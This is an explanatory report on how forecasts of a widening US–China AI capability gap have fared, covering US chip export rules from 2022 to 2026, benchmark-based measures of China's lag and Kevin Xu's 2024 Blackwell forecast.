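# Forecasts of a widening or lasting US–China AI gap, and how they have fared

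## What was being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

The US–China AI gap is the difference in ability between the best AI models from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Since 2023, analysts, think tanks, company heads and officials have tried to predict how large the gap would be in 2026 or 2027. Most started from the fact that the United States has far more AI chips than China and has used export controls since October 2022 to limit China's supply. They disagreed about whether a lead in chips would produce a comparable lead in models.

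### Why forecasters started from chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Using the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and each answer takes more arithmetic. Both stages need chips that do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, and the best known come from the American company Nvidia. The processing power these chips supply is usually called "compute".

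A laboratory needs compute long before and long after the main training run. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that researchers have to test each new design idea in a series of experiments. Once a model exists, chips also limit how many copies its owner can run at once, and how fast. So a country short of chips can fall behind by training smaller models, testing fewer ideas, and serving fewer users.

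*6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gathers several versions of the argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called compute "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, had said in July 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips and never money. China was better placed on other inputs, since it generates more energy than the United States and a growing share of the top AI researchers work there. That left chips as the obvious bottleneck, and the one that Washington could tighten. The export controls rest on the same reasoning. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls' purpose as slowing China's progress by limiting its access to critical computing inputs.

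Forecasters still have to infer capability from chips. A developer can use its chips more efficiently than a rival, rent chips abroad, or train its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Forecasts depended heavily on how much weight forecasters gave these workarounds.

### US chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The dates and terms below for the period up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) unless the entry names another source.

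- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and of tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.
- October 2023: New rules took account of a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. In November Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 that kept fast memory and suited inference.
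- December 2024: BIS added China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, and on more chipmaking equipment. It also put 140 entities on its list of restricted buyers.
- January 2025: The AI Diffusion Rule set out a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. BIS announced in May that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it.
- April 2025: The government told Nvidia on 9 April that H20 exports to China needed a licence, and on 14 April that this would last indefinitely. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed both dates in a securities filing. The Congressional Research Service places the H20 control in May, but the company's own filing is the better evidence.
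- July and August 2025: Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised to grant H20 licences, Verdict reported. BIS approved sales in August, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025 and January 2026: On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with case-by-case review, and limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers.
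- 19 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licensing to chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November 2026 rule closes a gap in the earlier rules. Chinese companies could use Nvidia processors abroad without importing them, as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) explained. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre, or a linked group of them, now needs a licence once it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The January rule covers chips rated below 21,000 units, so the threshold is more than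 570 chips of the H200's class, which is small compared with a modern training cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Policy tightened, loosened and tightened again, so the date of a forecast matters. For example, an analyst writing in May 2025 knew that the H20 ban was indefinite but could not know that it would last about three months.

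### Three claims that often run together

"America's AI lead will grow" can mean that the ratio of US to Chinese compute will grow, that China will fall more months behind, or that a lag of a given length will matter more. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

The compute ratio is US compute divided by Chinese compute, and its value depends on what one counts. If the United States owns 10 million equivalent chips and China owns 2 million, the ratio of their stocks is 5. If the United States then adds another 10 million over the next year and China adds 1 million, the ratio of that year's supply is 10, but the ratio of the stocks rises only to about 6.7. Comparing the largest company on each side could give a third ratio, which may be the most relevant one for training a single very large model. Nobody can check a forecast of "ten times the compute" without knowing which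 of these ratios it refers to.

Converting a compute ratio into a time lag requires a growth rate. If China has a quarter of US compute, and US compute has been doubling every year, the United States was at China's present level two years ago. If US compute has been quadrupling every year, it was there one year ago. At that faster pace, even a ratio of eight puts China only a year and a half behind, compared with two years for a ratio of four at the slower pace. The ratio can therefore rise while the lag in compute shrinks. A lag in compute also doesn't translate directly into a lag in capability, because of the escape routes described above.

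The claim about strategic effect is about how much advantage a lead gives. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can handle, measured by the time a human would need, doubles about every four months. At that pace, the leader's models can always handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as those of a follower six months behind. When the leader's models can manage an eight-hour task, the follower's can manage one of just under three hours. A year later the figures are 64 hours and about 23. The lag is still six months, but the leader can now hand over more than a week of skilled work at a time. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research put the most weight on this claim, because they think a few months at the right moment could decide the contest. Testing it would take evidence of what the leader did with its head start, which measurements of lag don't provide.

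### Lag, catch-up time and score gap

scaling01 separates two ways of measuring the distance in time. The backward-looking measure asks how long ago the leading US models had reached the level of the best Chinese model today. That is the lag, and anyone with a record of past scores can calculate it. The forward-looking measure asks how long the best Chinese model will need to reach today's US frontier, meaning the level of the most capable American models. That is the catch-up time, and it is itself a forecast, since it depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and methods. The score gap is simpler: the best US score minus the best Chinese score on a given test or index, on a given date.

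An invented example shows how the three can differ. A leading country's score on an index rises by 6 points a year until month 12 and by 14 points a year after that. A second country follows the same path six months later.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 106 | 103 | 3 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 113 | 106 | 7 points | 6 months |
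| 24 | 120 | 113 | 7 points | 6 months |

The score gap more than doubles although the follower's lag in time has not changed. If a chip shortage at month 24 then cuts the follower's progress to 7 points a year, it will take twelve months to gain the 7 points it needs to reach the leader's current score of 120. At month 24, the lag is still six months, but the catch-up time is already twelve. Many chip-based forecasts predict this kind of slowdown, and a lag measured too early would wrongly appear to refute them.

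The two speeds in the table come from measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability advanced by 6 points a year. A constant lag of six months would mean a gap of 3 points at the slower pace and 7 at the faster. Epoch AI measured a similar average lag, seven months, for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025.

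The ECI puts many tests on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope s, and then fits all of them together so that the expected score on a test comes as close as possible to

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. The method can compare models that have taken different sets of tests, and it gives more credit for progress on hard ones. Points on this scale do not convert into a fixed number of months. Epoch AI estimated that the gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. It compared those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released more than eight months apart.

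The choice of index matters at least as much. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. scaling01 prefers the ECI as a measure of general capability because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index's weight. Both results are ranges because a Chinese model usually scores between two American models, and the lag depends on whose release date is used. Fitting a trend line through each country's models avoids that problem but can hide a sudden jump.

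Dates are somewhat uncertain too. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The usual measures track the public frontier, meaning the best models customers can use, so they leave out any models the laboratories are holding back.

### The scoring rule

Each entry records when the forecaster made the prediction, the exact claim, the quantity it concerns, the deadline, and any conditions. The quantity must be one of those defined above, because a forecast about chip supply can come true without being much evidence about models. Each forecast gets one of five verdicts, based on evidence up to early December 2026.

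| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The deadline has passed and the evidence matches the claim |
| Partly borne out | One part of the claim came true and another did not, or reasonable measures disagree |
| Not borne out | The deadline has passed, any conditions held, and the evidence contradicts the claim |
| Still open | The deadline lies ahead; the entry states what result would decide it |
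| Too vague to score | The claim has no quantity or deadline that evidence could contradict |

Some forecasters wrote only that "the gap" would widen by a certain date, without saying whether they meant the lag or the score gap. If both moved in the same direction, the omission doesn't affect the verdict. If they did not, as in the table of invented scores, the forecast is at best partly borne out. The verdict applies only to the claim, not the argument behind it, since a forecaster can be right about the lag and wrong about its cause.

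A conditional forecast whose condition failed does not count as wrong, whatever happened to the models. But it can be hard to tell whether a condition failed. Suppose an analyst predicted in late 2025 that China would fall further behind if the United States kept the H200 out of China. On paper, that condition failed on 15 January 2026. Yet a Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and Ostrovsky noted reports that Chinese customs had at first blocked the chips. When a forecast's reasoning depends on chips in use, deliveries are a better test of its condition than the wording of a rule. The same applies to forecasts that assumed Washington would cut off Chinese access to overseas data centres. The rule on that access came into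 force on 19 November 2026, and existing suppliers have until February to get their licences, so models released by early December cannot yet show its effect.

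## How far Chinese models actually trailed, 2023 to late 2026

On broad tests of ability, the best Chinese model has usually been four to eight months behind the best American one. Yet several widely quoted rankings from 2026 show the two countries nearly level, mostly because those rankings use different tests.

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months on its Capabilities Index (ECI), with a range of four to 14 months, using data that end in December 2025. American companies made every model at the top of the index over that period. For 2026, the most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

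Other measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gave the best US model a lead of 2.7%, according to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) and later at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, China Daily, 2026). The newest comparison, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), ranked models on a very hard new test.

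| Date | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Best models on Arena, a ranking by user votes | US ahead by more than 300 points | Rogelberg |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best models on the ECI | Average lag 7 months, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 against the best of four US models | US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | CAISI |
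| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed 2.0 on Arena | US ahead by 39 points, or 2.7% | Rogelberg |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI test suite | Lag of about 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence gap | 9% | ChinaTechNews.com |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, CAISI test suite | Level with a US model 6 months older | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence gap | 6% | ChinaTechNews.com |
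| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI | Lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months; 6.1 by trend lines | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months; 2.9 by trend lines | scaling01 |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence gap | About 3% | China Daily |
| November 2026 | Best models on GDPx | Best US score 19.3%; every Chinese model below 10.1% | Kan and colleagues |

### Lags on the Epoch index

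The lag averaged seven months but varied a good deal. The lags below were calculated with scaling01's method of bracketing a Chinese model between two record-setting American ones, using scores that Epoch AI has published in several tables. Each lag is measured on the day the Chinese model came out.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI score | American models just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
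| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

These brackets are approximate because each score has a margin of error of several points and Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. DeepSeek-V3.2's score, for example, rose from 144.6 in one table to 146.5 in a later one.

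The lag doubled in the second half of 2025. The best Chinese score rose by less than a point between July and December, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro raised the American record to 154.2. Moonshot then reversed much of the increase in the lag in the first half of 2026. A forecast of a widening gap would have looked well supported in December 2025 but wrong seven months later. The lag shows no steady trend across these five releases.

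Epoch AI's four-month figure measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, though people often quote it as China's lag. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, noted that the figure was slightly larger than the three months Epoch AI had reported in October 2025. The two lags are related because most leading open models are Chinese. But OpenAI and Google also release open models, and some Chinese flagships, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

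### Kimi K3 as a worked example

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model by a wide margin. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 from early results, some from Epoch AI's tests and some from Moonshot's own.

That score put Kimi K3 just above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and just below its GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released those models on 5 February and 5 March 2026, 161 and 133 days before Kimi K3 came out, so the lag is between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Weighting by the scores gives an estimate of 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.3-Codex.

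Trend lines through each country's record-setting models show Chinese models trailing by 6.1 months. The lines average over earlier releases, so one unusually good Chinese model changes the result only slightly. scaling01 prefers this figure as a guide to the underlying pace.

The margin of error matters more than the choice between those methods. scaling01's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, the bottom of that range matches the GPT-5.2 models of December 2025, which would mean a lag of seven months. The top matches GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old at the time. The data support no more precise an estimate than about five months, give or take two.

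The score gap on the same day was about 4.5 points, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 160. scaling01 also used the trend lines to project when Chinese models would reach later American scores, but those projections are themselves forecasts.

### How CAISI measures the lag

CAISI's method closely resembles the ECI's. Both use item response theory, a family of statistical models that comes from exam scoring, but CAISI's simpler version fits only capability and difficulty, without a slope. CAISI uses individual tasks where it can, and it fixes the weights in advance so that each subject area counts equally, as does each test within an area. It puts capabilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

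DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on that scale in the May 2026 report, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The individual results, in per cent, show where that lag came from.

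| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
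| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro averages 88% on the first six tests, against 87% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February. On those tests alone, DeepSeek would look two or three months behind. This is close to DeepSeek's own view that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the last three tests, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. Those three account for half the score under CAISI's weighting.

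GLM-5.2 showed the same split. Z.ai described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% in CAISI's tests, against 87.1% for Opus 4.8. CAISI's own private benchmark, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, against 80.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 78.0% for GPT-5.5, which any customer could use.

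The lag fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the test results hardly support rapid progress. Outside cyber tasks, the two models' scores on the tests they both took differ by about two points or less. GLM-5.2 did beat V4 Pro on CTF-Archive, a cyber test, by 39% to an estimated 32%. The second report also has no results for abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, so part of the improvement may come from a change in the mix of tests.

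CAISI's earlier reports don't give a lag in months, but their results are similar. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but trailed it on SWE-Bench Verified, by 56.2% to 63.0%, and on one of the two cyber tests, by 40.0% to 73.5%.

Kimi K3 has had a narrower government test, covering only cyber tasks, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32% on a set of 41 tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step exercise, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 in cyber tasks, but its overall cyber rating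 is based only on the 41-task set and doesn't measure general ability.

### Can CAISI's figures be trusted?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls and has a stake in how Chinese models score. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out in September 2025, CAISI published a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the department would prefer tests on which Chinese models do badly.

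In response to the charge of cherry-picking, the May report says that CAISI committed to its test suite before seeing V4 Pro's results. Some of CAISI's findings also favor Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests, and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release.

But committing to the tests in advance does not show that the weights are right. Cyber and abstract reasoning each counted for a fifth of V4 Pro's score, and each was measured by a single test. Someone who cares mainly about science or everyday office work could just as honestly choose other weights and find a shorter lag.

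PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot rerun it and have to take its results on trust. But secrecy also keeps developers from training on the questions, which is a real danger with public tests because their questions and answers circulate online. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on two public tests. This makes it unlikely that a faulty installation caused the low scores, though it can't confirm that PortBench itself is a fair test.

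Some details of the set-up could still favour one side. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommended. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also gave all models the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which can hurt a model that needs to write more before it reaches an answer. Artificial Analysis's page *GLM-5.3 (max)* reports that this later Chinese model wrote 170 million output tokens across the firm's whole index, against a median of 72 million for comparable models.

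For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with some of their outer safety filters switched off, although customers get them with the filters on. The results therefore show what the models can do, which may be more than the public can get from them, especially on cyber tasks.

None of this makes the eight-month figure wrong, but it is an estimate for a particular mix of subjects that leans toward difficult, multi-step work. The ECI, which uses different tests and comes from an organisation outside government, gave a gap of five to six months for Kimi K2.6, released in the same month that CAISI tested V4 Pro. The two sources differ by a few months but agree that China was behind.

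### Why other measures show near parity

The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro's average is about 4% lower than GPT-5.5's on the first six tests in the table above, and 46% lower on the other three. Every leading model scores above 90% on several of the first six, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

In the Bloomberg Intelligence series, the gap between US and Chinese models averaged 10 to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell to 6% that month and about 3% by October. ChinaTechNews.com mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, in connection with the June figure, but neither that site nor China Daily explains how the gap was calculated. The fall could mean that Chinese models caught up, that the tests became too easy to separate the leaders, or some of both. The percentages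 also can't be converted into a lag in months.

Stanford's 2.7% is also hard to interpret. It comes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess, where only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Claude Opus 4.6's 39-point lead over Dola-Seed 2.0 implies that users would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Dividing that lead by a total rating gives a percentage with no clear meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any votes.

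Even so, the gap on Arena has narrowed. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points, which implies that users would choose the American answer at least 85% of the time. Kimi K3 has since come first on one of Arena's specialised rankings, for web-page code, with a score of 1,679 according to Counterpoint Research, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. But Arena votes measure which answer people like, and most people don't ask questions that only the strongest model can handle.

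The Artificial Analysis index comes closer to a broad test, but its emphasis on agent tasks and short coding problems suits recent Chinese models. scaling01 used the relationship between earlier models' scores on this index and their ECI scores to predict an ECI of 158.3 for Kimi K3, 2.8 points above the direct estimate. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier, that gap equals about two and a half months of progress, which is most of the difference between the two trend-line lags for Kimi K3. The prediction had a wide margin of error, so this one result can't prove that the index overstates the capabilities of Chinese models in general.

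Developers' own announcements have a more obvious bias. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests involved images or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. In Epoch AI's own run of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. In August, NDTV reported a similar claim from Alibaba, that its Qwen3.8 Max Preview was second only to Fable 5.

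Some analysts took the July results as proof that the lag had nearly disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. That conclusion fits the Artificial Analysis ranking, where Kimi K3 trailed only two very recent American releases, but it is hard to reconcile with the results from FrontierMath, the cyber tests or the ECI.

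Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, offer an explanation that fits much of this evidence. They argue that each benchmark belongs to an era. It separates models well when it is new, but developers then train toward it until every model scores highly. They count three eras so far, led by larger models, reasoning and agents. In each era, an American laboratory jumps ahead first, then the others work out how it did so and close the gap. In their tests, the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era.

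A follower can speed up in that sense without getting any closer to the current leader. If the leader has advanced by the time the follower matches the leader's first model, the lag stays the same. Tests from the current era will show near parity toward the end of that era, and the next generation of tests will show a gap again. Even optimistic Chinese assessments are consistent with this. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

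### The position in December 2026

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November, is the first of that next generation to cover the latest models. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology, software and AI research. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. The top model on release day, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12%.

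By 26 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Those two companies held the top four places. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9% and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%. Every Chinese model therefore ranked seventh or lower, with at most about half of Astra's score, even though Alibaba and Moonshot had both released notable new models that month. If anything, these scores understate the American lead in ability, because safety filters blocked some of Astra's and Fable's answers in cyber, biology and alignment.

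On GDPx, the American lead in late 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the gap was not simply one between countries. Google has access to vast numbers of chips, yet its best model was closer to the best Chinese model than to Astra.

Chinese models were stronger on price and popularity. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only non-OpenAI model on the list of best scores for the money, though only at the cheapest end. China Daily reported that it was also the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, processing about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to early October.

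Artificial Analysis also gives a more favorable picture of quality. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on its index in August, ranking eighth among 181 comparable entries. But Artificial Analysis's *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists two new versions of the index in the first week of September, one of which replaced an agent test and made the coding test harder. The difference between GLM-5.3's August score and an American model's November score would therefore reflect changes in the index as well as in the models.

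GDPx gives a score gap and a ranking but no lag in months. For forecasts that give the gap in months or years, the best recent evidence is still Kimi K3's lag of roughly five to six months in July. The November ranking makes it unlikely that China had caught up by the end of the year, but it is not enough to tell whether the lag had grown or shrunk since July.

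## Kevin Xu's 2024 forecast that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would widen the gap in 2026

*The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu, 2024) is the clearest dated forecast of a widening gap. Kevin Xu, a former GitHub employee who founded the investment firm Interconnected Capital, published it in his newsletter, Interconnected, on 14 October 2024. He expected Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, to give American labs an advantage because export controls would keep the chips from Chinese labs. By July 2026 the gap was narrower than it had been at the end of 2025. According to the White House, Moonshot probably used Blackwell chips to train Kimi K3, the model that narrowed the gap.

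### Why Blackwell was supposed to matter

Xu restated the argument on 18 November 2024 in Interconnected's *What Does Hitting Scaling Law Limit Mean for US China AI Competition*. He expected the gap to widen by 2026, when Blackwell would reach the global market in volume but not China, where export controls barred it. He thought that having the most advanced chips at scale helped a laboratory most in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

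Nvidia advertised four times Hopper's training speed for Blackwell systems with 72 chips in one rack. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that share it have to exchange data constantly during training. Links inside a rack are much faster than links between separate servers, which lets the 72 chips work almost as one machine. Big cloud companies do most of the large-scale installation of these racks, which fits Xu's claim in the subtitle of his October post that Blackwell moves the "chip war" to the "cloud war".

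In the November post, Xu wrote that the controls were already keeping China "reliably 1-2 years behind", a much larger gap than Epoch AI's average of seven months. He did not predict how large the gap would become.

Xu added that the controls would gradually become less effective if bigger pre-training runs stopped improving models, though he thought this was unlikely to happen soon. OpenAI had recently released its first reasoning model, o1, and Xu thought a shift from training to inference would favour China. Two months after his forecast, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which trailed by only one to four months on Epoch AI's index.

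### When American laboratories got the chips

Blackwell spread slowly at first. Xu noted reports of the chips overheating in his November 2024 post. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still relied mainly on Hopper. Companies may not have disclosed their newest clusters, so the count probably understates Blackwell's share.

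When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it listed Blackwell racks alongside Hopper chips as part of its training infrastructure. In February 2026 it said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex on Blackwell racks. Neither statement gives Blackwell's share of the training, but both fit Xu's expectation that Blackwell would begin to affect models around 2026. By then Nvidia was shipping the chips in very large quantities. Its data-centre revenue reached $75.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026, 92% more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter China AI Dispatch.

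The gap widened earlier than Xu forecast. China's lag on the Epoch index doubled in the second half of 2025, while most of the largest known clusters still ran on Hopper chips. It then shrank in the first half of 2026, as American labs were releasing models trained on Blackwell. The new chips may have contributed to the last American gains of 2025, but they can hardly explain most of that year's widening. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, so part of the American lead never depended on Blackwell.

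### How much smuggling mattered

Chips can still be smuggled into China despite a ban on sales. By November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips had reached China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

A supply of that size could matter if one company controlled enough of it. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared China's supply with the roughly 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's xAI had gathered in Memphis. It concluded that China had access to enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, despite a large overall disadvantage. Training a frontier model takes a certain number of chips in one place, and a country can have that many while owning far fewer in total than its rival. CSIS expected the requirement to rise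 into the millions by 2030, which would make a national shortage harder to work around.

Blackwell chips reached China too, though the documented quantities are small. Stan described financing documents, first reported by Bloomberg, for an August 2026 deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, fewer than four racks' worth. The price was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was 350% above the American rate. Moonshot disputed the documents and denied any business relationship with the servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor.

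One complete rack also turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, but how it then reached China remains unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). One rack has little effect on the US–China balance of compute. Racks are also much harder to smuggle than single chips, because each one weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling.

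### Looser controls and rented chips

The forecast depended on Chinese laboratories not having access to Blackwell chips. Smuggling could undermine it, and so could Washington loosening the controls or Chinese companies renting Blackwell systems abroad.

The Trump administration loosened the controls, but only on the H20 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. A memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

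Even the H200 made little difference at first, because Chinese customs blocked it. American rules required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to limit their Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations, according to AI Central, a newsletter. China AI Dispatch reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that spring that revenue from China was essentially zero.

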